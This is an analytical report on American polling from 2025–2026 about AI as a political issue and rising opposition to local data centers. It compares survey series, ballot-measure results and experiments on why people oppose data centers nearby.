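More Americans treated AI as a political priority by the end of the summer. In a September 2026 poll by Navigator, a progressive polling project, 16% named AI as a priority, more than double the share the previous December. The cost of living still ranked far higher.

AI quickly became a higher priority for Americans, partly during months when several measures of general opinion about it stayed level. This is possible because people who already disliked AI can come to think it matters more.

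In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be important priorities in the government's approach to AI. Respondents were choosing among goals for AI policy and were not asked to weigh AI against health care or prices.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. Voters who care about AI but think neither party would handle it better have little reason to change their vote over it.

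### Possible causes

A good explanation of the shift should involve something that happened before opinion changed and mattered most to the people whose views changed most. No pollster designed these surveys to separate possible causes, but when opinion changed and which groups changed most are evidence against some explanations.

Fear for jobs has the most support. Expectations of job loss rose in the Gallup, Quinnipiac and Pew series, and the 14-point rise was the largest of any that Quinnipiac recorded. They also rose steeply among young adults. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs grew from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In Pew's surveys, expectations of fewer jobs changed as follows:

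| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |

The best-known layoffs came too late to explain all of this. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on a single day in April 2026, and both cited investment in AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Quinnipiac had finished interviewing on March 23. The layoffs could have influenced Gallup's respondents in May and Pew's in June, but people expected fewer jobs even before the layoffs.

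Expectations about jobs also moved differently from general pessimism about AI over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Gallup's respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting fewer jobs fell by only two. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, even though the public became more negative about AI's effect on society.

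Something other than jobs must therefore have driven most of YouGov's early rise. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about growing dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. Concern about a loss of human creativity and drive rose from 44% to 49%, and concern about deepfakes from 58% to 63%. The share who did not trust AI to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. Each change is modest for samples of about 1,100, but all four were increases.

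Most workers were also not worried about losing their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2023. More than twice that share of adults expected job opportunities to shrink. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect this, at 71% and 73%, although chatbots mainly threaten office work. People seem to have been judging the labor market as a whole, and much of what they know about it comes from the news.

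Distrust of AI companies grew by some measures. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. In both polls, only 5% said yes, while the share who said no rose from 37% to 47%. Most of that increase came from people who had previously said they did not know enough to answer. Gallup found that among adults under 30, the age group that turned against AI most sharply, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

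Other measures of distrust changed little. The share telling Quinnipiac that businesses are not open enough about their use of AI rose from 73% to 76%, and Pew found no change between August 2024 and February 2026 in the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Distrust was already widespread while Gallup's respondents were becoming more positive about AI. It is also hard to say whether distrust of businesses or negative views of AI came first, because people who decide that AI is harmful have a new reason to distrust the businesses that use it.

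Democrats may have come to associate AI with Trump, which could explain why their views shifted on Pew's measure while Republicans' views did not. Only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI in September 2026. This explanation would also fit the widening gap between liberals and conservatives on the risk of extinction from AI.

But party does not appear to explain the whole shift among young adults. Between 2025 and 2026, concern on Pew's question rose by five points among Democrats and by eight among adults under 30. Even if every young adult were a Democrat and had moved as other Democrats did, the rise would have been only five points, though with groups of this size the three-point difference could be due to chance. The decline in Republicans' trust in business doesn't fit a purely partisan explanation either.

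Electricity bills are a weaker explanation for the change in general attitudes. Attitudes toward AI worsened most among young adults, who are less likely than older adults to own a home and pay its bills. None of the trend questions in the table mentions energy. Higher bills may have contributed to the answers about harm in day-to-day life, but they don't easily explain why people also came to expect more harm in education. The rise in worry about the environment that Pew found in October could reflect concern about the power and water AI uses rather than household costs.

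AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Incidents involving them after March 2026 cannot have caused the rise in Quinnipiac's polling, and the share of people expecting AI to harm their daily lives did not grow between March and September. Such incidents could have contributed to the October increase in the number of people who told Pew that AI was moving too fast, but the calls for a slowdown from AI companies' leaders or a delayed reaction to the spring layoffs would explain it just as well.

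News coverage is harder to rule out, since it could have made the public aware of any of these other causes. Quinnipiac's two polls offer some indirect evidence that it played a role. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. But the share who said AI had at least some impact on their daily lives did not rise (53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026), and about three-quarters in both years trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever.

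People became much more pessimistic about what AI would do, but reported little change in how it was already affecting them. This suggests they were responding more to what they had read or heard than to their own experience. The evidence is not conclusive, because the averages could hide experiences that improved for some people and worsened for others, and Quinnipiac did not ask what news respondents had followed.

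Pew and Gallup could test these explanations by following individual panel members. If people who had lost work, or whose employer had cut staff, turned against AI more than similar people who had not, that would be good evidence for the jobs explanation. The same comparison would work for people whose electricity bills had risen. Testing the effect of news would be harder, since people who already worry about AI probably read more about it.

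## The fall in support for local data centers, 2025–2026

In August 2025, 43% of registered voters supported having a data center near where they live and 42% opposed it. A year later, 75% were opposed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news outlet Heatmap, asked the question in the same words both times, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opinion among the public as a whole did not shift even half as much on any of the trend questions about AI itself.

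### Five series and their pace

At least five polling series have repeated a question about local data centers. The longest, by the online polling company Change Research, appears in *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). The company's research arm, Embold Research, runs Heatmap's surveys and its own Compass Poll, which Techstrong.it describes. Politico's poll, by the London company PF Global, asks about data centers within three miles of people's homes. Only the Annenberg Public Policy Center's series clearly uses probability samples. It began with *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and continued with *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

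| Series | Latest sample | What people were asked about | Share opposed | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters | Building data centers in their local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December), 65% (April 2026) | 3.0 |
| Heatmap Pro | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near where they live | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (May), 75% (August) | 3.2 to May |
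| Embold Compass Poll | 2,244 registered voters | A data center in their area | 52% (December 2025), 70% (May 2026) | 3.6 |
| Politico | Adults | Data centers within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026), 50% (October) | 2.4 |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July) | 3.0 |

The levels differ widely, but the rates are similar, and chance could account for the differences between the rates. Annenberg's two surveys each had a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the margin on its 12-point rise is about five points, and the monthly rate could be anywhere from just under two points to just over four. All five rates fall within that range.

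The agreement between Heatmap, Embold and Change Research is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same polling firm is behind all three. Embold and Change Research both report 52% for December 2025, possibly from a single survey. Annenberg and Politico, which hired other companies, provide better confirmation, as does Navigator, whose figure rose from 32% in December to 58% in September (Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

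In Heatmap's polls, opposition to local data centers rose by 9 points in the six months to February 2026, then by 20 points in the three months to May. Between May and August it rose by four points, only slightly more than chance would produce. Part of the slowdown was probably unavoidable, since by May only 29% of voters did not already oppose a local data center.

Nearly all of the growth was in strong opposition. In Embold's series, the share strongly opposed rose from 36% to 58%, while the share mildly opposed fell by four points. Annenberg's figure for strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. In Annenberg's surveys, the share in favor fell by seven points, from 21% to 14%, and the share taking neither side fell by five, so the change was not just undecided people making up their minds.

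In October 2026, the month President Trump suggested that developers pay residents a "dividend", Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time payment they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. A majority said that no amount would be enough, and the median among those who named a price was about $10,000, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). The question was hypothetical, so fewer people might refuse a real offer. But when a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposed paying residents $10,000 each, some of them compared it to a bribe.

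Republicans, Democrats and independents all turned against local data centers. In Heatmap's August 2026 survey, net support was −43 among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats, Common Dreams reports. In December 2025, Change Research had found that 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported building data centers locally, compared with 24% of Democratic-leaning voters. By April 2026, a small majority of Republicans opposed it. Rural voters, who might expect to gain most from new jobs and tax revenue, were also heavily opposed in August, with net support of −63.

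### Why results from different polls do not make a trend

Estimates of opposition to local data centers in the last two months of 2025 ranged from Navigator's 32% to more than 60%. Ipsos found 47% opposed and 38% in favor in a November survey of 4,000 residents for the real estate company Redfin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*. Change Research found 52% opposed in early December. Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology reported the highest figure, from a December survey of 2,000 registered voters conducted through YouGov. A Harvard survey in November, also conducted through YouGov, found the public almost evenly divided.

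Opinion cannot have moved that much within weeks, so most of the range must come from differences between the surveys. One difference is that Redfin and the Caltech researchers asked about "AI data centers", while others left out AI. Change Research tested the effect of mentioning AI in April 2026 by describing data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as storing and processing data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51% to 55%, but made almost no difference to local opposition. The wording may have mattered more in 2025, when fewer people connected data centers with AI.

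Offering a neutral answer affects the results much more. Annenberg offered one in early spring 2026, and 30% of respondents chose it, while 49% were opposed. A few weeks later, Change Research found 65% opposed. Among people who took a side, opposition was nearly the same in both surveys, at 70% in Annenberg's and 72% in Change Research's, so the 16-point difference is not good evidence of a jump in opposition.

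Some of these surveys also covered only registered voters, while others covered all adults. Opposition was higher when the proposed data centers were closer to home. In Change Research's April survey, 53% opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed them in the local area, and 73% or 74% opposed them on property near their own home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Stockton University's New Jersey survey, where voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally but 65% opposed one in their own town.

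These differences persisted as opinion hardened. In June 2026, when Annenberg found 61% opposed, a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners found 34% opposed to a data center near their home and 38% in favor (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)). In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition among voters 18 points below Heatmap's August figure. Voters had rejected data centers almost everywhere they could that month, although treating those two results as a trend would suggest that opposition was collapsing.

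News reports have made this mistake in the other direction. Thubron, in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, writes that opposition in Gallup's poll rose from 47% in late 2025. But Gallup first asked the question in March 2026, when 71% were opposed (The Washington Times, 2026). The 47% matches the Ipsos survey for Redfin. Thubron also writes that support fell by 49 points in nine months, although only 43% had supported a local data center to begin with. The 49 points are the drop in net support that Heatmap reported, from +1 to −48. Opposition rose by 29 points over those months.

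The same caution applies to an apparent reversal by age. In the Redfin survey, about half of Generation Z and millennials supported an AI data center in their neighborhood, compared with 22% of baby boomers. By summer 2026, Annenberg found adults under 30 the most opposed, at 70%, compared with 57% of people aged 65 and over. Young people may well have turned against local data centers, since they also turned against AI more sharply than others did. But the two surveys asked different questions of different samples, and neither pollster has published results by age for both periods.

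### Local opposition rose while views of AI stayed level

Annenberg asked the same people about data centers and about AI in general. Between its two surveys, the share opposed to local data centers rose by 12 points. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Neither of these last two changes is larger than chance would produce. With a margin of error of about five points, the surveys are consistent with a rise of about two points in negative views of AI, but not with one near 12.

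In the summer figures, 61% of adults opposed a local data center, but only 39% expected AI to harm the country. At least 22% of adults, more than a third of the opponents, therefore opposed a data center nearby without expecting AI's overall impact to be negative.

Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users, but the two groups opposed local data centers at similar rates (64% and 60%). Voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement also viewed AI development more favorably than local data centers. In an October 2026 CNBC poll, about 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one, according to Political Wire's *Trump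 AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

A rise in opposition to data centers is poor evidence that Americans have become more hostile to AI. Opposition to data centers rose sharply during those four months, but Annenberg found no similarly large shift when it asked about AI directly.

Some researchers nevertheless think that people answering questions about data centers are really judging AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed 1,991 adults in July 2026 and randomly varied whether the proposed facility was a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the AI industry as a whole when the proposal is for a data center. In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*, Seb Wride of the polling company Public First also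 attributes the growth in opposition partly to rising concern about AI in general.

This could be true without contradicting Annenberg's results. Someone who already disliked AI in March may not have connected it with a data center proposed nearby until June, and could then have turned against data centers without changing their view of AI. Dislike of AI could therefore explain much of the level of opposition, and a new awareness of what data centers are for could explain part of the rise. Annenberg's question about the country's next ten years may also not measure growing anger at AI companies, which is closer to what the Virginia researchers describe.

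In Annenberg's polling, opposition to data centers rose steeply over four months without a change in views of AI. Over a longer period the two opinions may also move together, as they did in Navigator's polls between December and September, when AI's net favorability fell by 17 points.

### Moratoria and state pauses

Local governments had begun to restrict data centers well before the November elections. By August 2026, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned them. New Orleans passed a one-year ban, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, developers canceled at least 20 projects after public opposition, giving up more than $41 billion in planned investment.

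*The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that in Heatmap's May survey, a majority supported some form of nationwide moratorium on data centers, and 40% strongly supported a temporary one. Even in the Milltown Partners poll, where more people wanted a nearby data center than opposed one, nearly half supported a temporary ban on construction and only 16% opposed it. Some people who favor a moratorium do not reject data centers but want answers about costs and water first.

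By early March, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to impose statewide moratoria on data centers. The governors of two large states then ordered pauses on permits. New York's legislature passed a data center bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on July 14. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers for up to a year while officials study their effects. It exempts applications that the state had already judged complete.

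In November 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". But on August 3, 2026, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's electric grid until they supplied information for an audit, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Abbott was running for reelection that November.

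Under the Texas pause, the order on grid connections could delay about 300 large data centers but left many other projects untouched, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). After the September order, the advocacy group Public Citizen found at least six new stormwater permits that it linked to data centers. Builders need these permits before they clear land. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) replied that it had suspended them (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026).

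Neither governor's pause could have caused the steepest rise in opposition, which came between February and May. Local restrictions and public opposition probably reinforced each other. Councils responded to angry residents, and each dispute gave people in other towns a reason to think about data centers.

### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

The first local referendum against data centers took place in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where voters approved limits on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban by 86% to 14% (CP&DR 2026, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*). Voters also sided against data centers in four more local votes before November.

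On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against data centers on 40 of them. According to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They rejected 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

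The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centers, so the result is weak evidence of whether people in Harwood want one.

Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the measures, used a slightly wider definition and counted 47. Voters sided against data centers on 46 of them, and the side favoring restrictions received a median of 77% of the vote.

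| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers who want certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees, and passed with 87% of the vote. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but are split over procedures. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from towns voting on their own measures, not from a framing experiment, so differences between towns may explain some of the gaps. Leaving out Harwood raises the average for planning rules from 51% to 57%.

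### How far the votes represent the country

The places that held these votes are not a random sample of American towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a project and residents have organized against it. One petition tracked in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. In a town where that many people will sign, opposition is already strong before the vote.

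Towns that welcome a data center, or do not mind one, rarely hold a referendum on it. In Maine, officials unanimously approved one on the site of a paper mill whose closure had eliminated hundreds of jobs in a small town. Nobody spoke for or against the proposal at the vote, MultiState reports. Some disputes also end before residents vote. In Mason, Michigan, opponents gathered 700 signatures against a data center ordinance they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it rather than hold a referendum.

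Ballot measures are also a small part of the local restrictions. Local governments and voters had passed more than 830 restrictions in 2026 by election week, according to Heatmap's *This Was Actually a Pretty Normal Week for Data Center Restrictions* (2026). The 40 ballot results of November 3 amount to about one in twenty of these. Still, 40 is about twice the year's weekly average of 19, so the week was busier than the title suggests.

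National polls suggest that the selection of towns did not distort the overall result much. In exit polls by NBC News and CBS News, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, almost the same as the median of 77% in the local measures. CBS found majorities against among Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%). Ballots have no neutral option, so the comparable figure from Annenberg's summer survey is the 81% opposed among people who took a side. These comparisons are rough because opposing a data center in a poll is easier than banning all of them by law.

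Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that data centers probably changed few votes for candidates. Democrats who campaigned against data centers won several prominent races, and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals. But Democrats gained ground across the country that day.

Estimates of how much data centers influenced voters vary widely with how the question is asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 89% for the cost of living. In an October survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but the survey also tested the effect of question format. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how strongly the candidates'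 stances on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% reported at least some effect. It first asked the other half whether those stances had mattered at all, and only those who said yes were asked how strongly. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

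## Why people oppose data centers near them

Opponents of local data centers most often mention water, electricity and pollution when pollsters ask for their reasons. Researchers have also studied the opposition with statistical models of who is opposed and with experiments that vary the cost, the facility or the information people read.

Each method of studying why people oppose data centers has a weakness. When asked for their reasons, people may repeat the one they have heard most often without knowing what moved them. A statistical model can show which beliefs go with opposition but not which came first, since someone who already dislikes a project will probably expect the worst of it. An experiment can show that changing the offer changes people's answers, but only for the changes the researchers tested.

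### The reasons people give

In a March 2026 Gallup telephone poll of 1,000 adults, 71% opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, while 7% were strongly in favor. In April, Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views in their own words. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic and better uses for the land. About as many mentioned economic harm, such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

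A minority of opponents cited their bills when giving reasons in their own words. The share would be below four in ten even if everyone who mentioned energy use or economic harm was thinking of their bill.

When people choose from a list, they pick bills most often. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, who could select as many answers as they liked.

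| What people would think about if a company proposed a data center nearby | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher energy or water prices | 59% |
| Negative environmental effects, such as pollution | 50% |
| Job losses from AI or automation | 44% |
| AI changing society for the worse | 37% |
| More jobs for the local community | 27% |
| More tax revenue for the local community | 27% |
| AI changing society for the better | 14% |

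Verasight asked everyone, not just opponents, so its figures are not directly comparable with Gallup's. Few opponents mentioned AI to Gallup, but 44% of Verasight's respondents selected job losses from AI. As in the polls on human extinction, more people pick AI from a list than bring it up themselves. Some may be picking complaints that played no part in forming their view.

Other polls also found that electricity was the top concern. *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), from the advocacy group Climate Power, asked respondents to pick the bigger concern from random pairs. They picked utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included them, and "excessive energy consumption" in 59%. In Politico's January 2026 poll, higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts were the most common answers for the main drawback of data centers. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, of whom 30% named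 job losses.

Asking people to rate each concern separately makes it harder to tell which matters most. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77% of voters were concerned about higher electricity bills and the same share about deals negotiated without public input. The questions stated each problem as a fact, and respondents could easily say they were concerned about all of them. A University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults in June 2026 had a similar problem. It asked how much five factors had influenced people's judgment: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80% said that all five had, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). When asked to answer in their own words, opponents most often wrote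 "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters most often wrote "jobs", "community" and "future".

Concern about AI's environmental impact has clearly grown. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 3,424 adults that AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute conducted in July and published in September. The share who were extremely or very concerned rose from 41% in 2025 to 53%, and the share expecting AI to hurt the environment more than it helps rose from 33% to 47%. Among adults under 30, high concern rose from 38% to 60%. The poll combined a probability sample with opt-in respondents, so the figure for young adults calls for some caution, but a 22-point rise is too large to dismiss.

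Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about that impact, compared with half of independents and four in ten Republicans. Only about three in ten adults were as concerned about meat production or air travel. A majority of all adults were also highly concerned about data centers' effects on local electricity prices or water supplies.

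Environmental worry explains opposition less well among Republicans than among Democrats. In Gallup's March poll, 39% of Republicans strongly opposed a local data center, but only 27% worried a great deal about data centers' environmental impact, so at least 12% must have had some other strong reason. Among Democrats, both figures were 56%.

### Which people are opposed

Gallup found that 78% of adults who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap was smaller for worry about the availability and cost of energy, with 73% of those who worry opposed and 65% of those who don't.

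Party alone cannot explain the 26-point gap in opposition between people who worry about the environment and those who don't. Democrats worry more about the environment, but their total opposition was only 12 points higher than Republicans' (75% to 63%). If party were the whole explanation, that gap could not exceed 12 points.

Comparing income groups is another rough test of whether concern about electricity bills explains the opposition. A given rise in bills hurts poorer households more, but opposition was 71% in households with incomes under $50,000, 74% in the middle group and 67% in those with at least $100,000. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

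The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults that Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, ran with YouGov in November 2025. Respondents said whether they would support each of four facilities in their area: a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large e-commerce warehouse. They also said how they thought such a facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and the quality of life.

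Ansolabehere scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, close to neutral, compared with 0.61 for warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants. Sixty-six percent of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices, and 58% thought it would increase pollution. But nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth.

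People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But people who expect higher prices often expect more pollution too, so this gap reflects both expectations. Ansolabehere therefore put all five expectations into one model, which in effect compares people who agree on four of them and differ on the fifth. The gap associated with prices fell by about half, to roughly 18 points.

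In one survey, expected quality of life had the strongest link with support for data centers. According to the Salata Institute, a climate research institute at Harvard, it was nearly three times as important as anything else in the model. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports that in the same survey it counted twice as much as electricity prices, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

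This result is weaker evidence of why people object than it seems. "Quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and ugly buildings, so asking about it is close to asking whether the project would be good or bad overall. Someone who opposes a data center because they distrust its owner could well say it would make life in the town worse. The model may also understate the effect of bills. If people expect higher bills to worsen their quality of life, the model attributes part of the effect of bills to quality of life.

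Ansolabehere's five ratings did not cover water, trust in technology companies or feelings about AI, so any of these could also be an important cause of opposition.

In May 2026, Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, asked 6,872 registered voters from online panels about AI and technology companies, with extra respondents in five states where companies are building data centers. Views of AI and large technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*. The consultancy concludes that the backlash is about more than the data centers themselves.

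Proximity explains very little, so that comparison does not show that distrust matters more than bills or water. Asked about specific concerns in the same survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the gains from AI going to companies instead of people like them. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that about half were concerned about the local environment. Milltown Partners also advises leading AI labs, and its *Behind the Backlash* offers readers "the messages most likely to move public opinion". A firm that sells advice on messages has an interest in finding that the problem is distrust, which messages might fix, rather than pollution.

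Axios reports another Milltown finding, that 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home. News coverage emphasized this finding but described it as only 8% living near one. The Pew Research Center estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many people either don't know about theirs or don't think of five miles as near.

This correction doesn't change the conclusion that opposition isn't mainly about proximity, since Pew found that living close to a data center makes little difference to people's views of them. Politico's January poll found more support for a new data center among people within a mile of an existing one (53%) than among people at least 20 miles away (31%). Data centers that have run quietly in cities for years may bother people less than a huge new campus planned for farmland.

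### What the experiments add

Politico's January 2026 poll of 2,093 adults measured how support for a nearby data center changed as the added cost to energy bills rose. At first, 37% supported a data center within three miles of their home, 28% were opposed and the rest took neither side. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that support halved if the project would add $10 a month to energy bills. At $25 a month, 48% of those originally open to a project opposed it. At $50, almost 60% of respondents were opposed.

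This is good evidence that data centers would lose much of their support if people saw a price. It is weaker evidence that bills explain existing opposition, because 63% of adults did not support data centers even before Politico mentioned a price. Some supporters had probably also already assumed a small rise in bills, since two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected one.

The think tank Third Way, which favors building more data centers, asked people about facilities that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to customers. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that 43% supported building such data centers in their state and 41% were opposed. Some opponents may not have believed the promise, but concerns about bills and water cannot easily explain all of the opposition when so much remains without them.

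*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, October 2026) described a poll in which support for statewide moratoria on data centers weakened when companies committed to paying the electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact.

Information about resource use seems to matter less than a promise to deal with it. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) tested the effect of such information in a December 2025 survey. All respondents read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month to train an AI model, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. The last third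 got no comparison.

More than 60% of every group was opposed, and the comparisons made little difference. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could have missed an effect of up to about five points. Some comparisons may also have lowered opposition while others raised it, since seven golf courses sounds modest and 17 Olympic pools sounds like a lot. Every group read the raw water and power figures first, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning them turns people against data centers. Reading them might be one reason Clark and Halsey found more opposition than other pollsters did in late 2025.

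The Rainey Center, a policy group, reached the opposite conclusion from a survey in May 2026. It read voters a statement that modern data centers recycle their water, and said its most important finding was that such "education" can shift opinion. The two results are compatible, because Clark and Halsey put the amount of water in context, while the Rainey Center told people that the problem had a solution. But some people who have just heard a reassuring statement will give the answer they think the pollster wants.

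Promising AI safety rules also reduced opposition. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% wanted to keep a data center out of their community when it came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when AI safety rules were attached (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*). Such rules don't lower electricity bills or save water, so the 19-point drop suggests that worries about AI are part of the local opposition. However, the institute campaigns for these rules, and words like "safety" and "guardrails" may reassure people about a project in general. Asking the same question with rules on noise or water instead would show whether the AI part mattered.

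The University of Virginia's July experiment, which randomly varied the kind of facility, found more opposition to a data center than to a warehouse or a nuclear power plant. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole 2026) attributes this to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. People also thought that a data center, unlike a warehouse, would bring few local jobs. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people who want to resist AI "are channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

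The random assignment shows that people react differently to data centers than to the other facilities, but not that distrust is the reason, because researchers cannot assign distrust at random. The evidence for that explanation comes from correlations between people's attitudes, and has the same weakness as the models.

Ansolabehere had concluded that Americans judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects, while the Virginia researchers think people are judging the AI industry. Opinion worsened rapidly in the eight months between the two surveys, so both conclusions could have been right at the time. The surveys also used different samples and compared data centers with mostly different facilities.

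The University of Virginia also tested which kinds of local investment the public would prefer developers to offer in return. It randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and asked for their views before and after. A test like this can help developers decide what to spend money on, but it can't show why people were opposed, because a generous investment might win over someone whose real complaint was noise.

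In the university's June survey, people who didn't support a local data center named the one-time tax rebate it would take to win their support. The median was $10,000 overall and among people with household incomes under $75,000, but $50,000 among those with incomes above $150,000. Among everyone in this group, 22% would accept only more than $1 million, though naming such a large sum can be an easy way of saying no.

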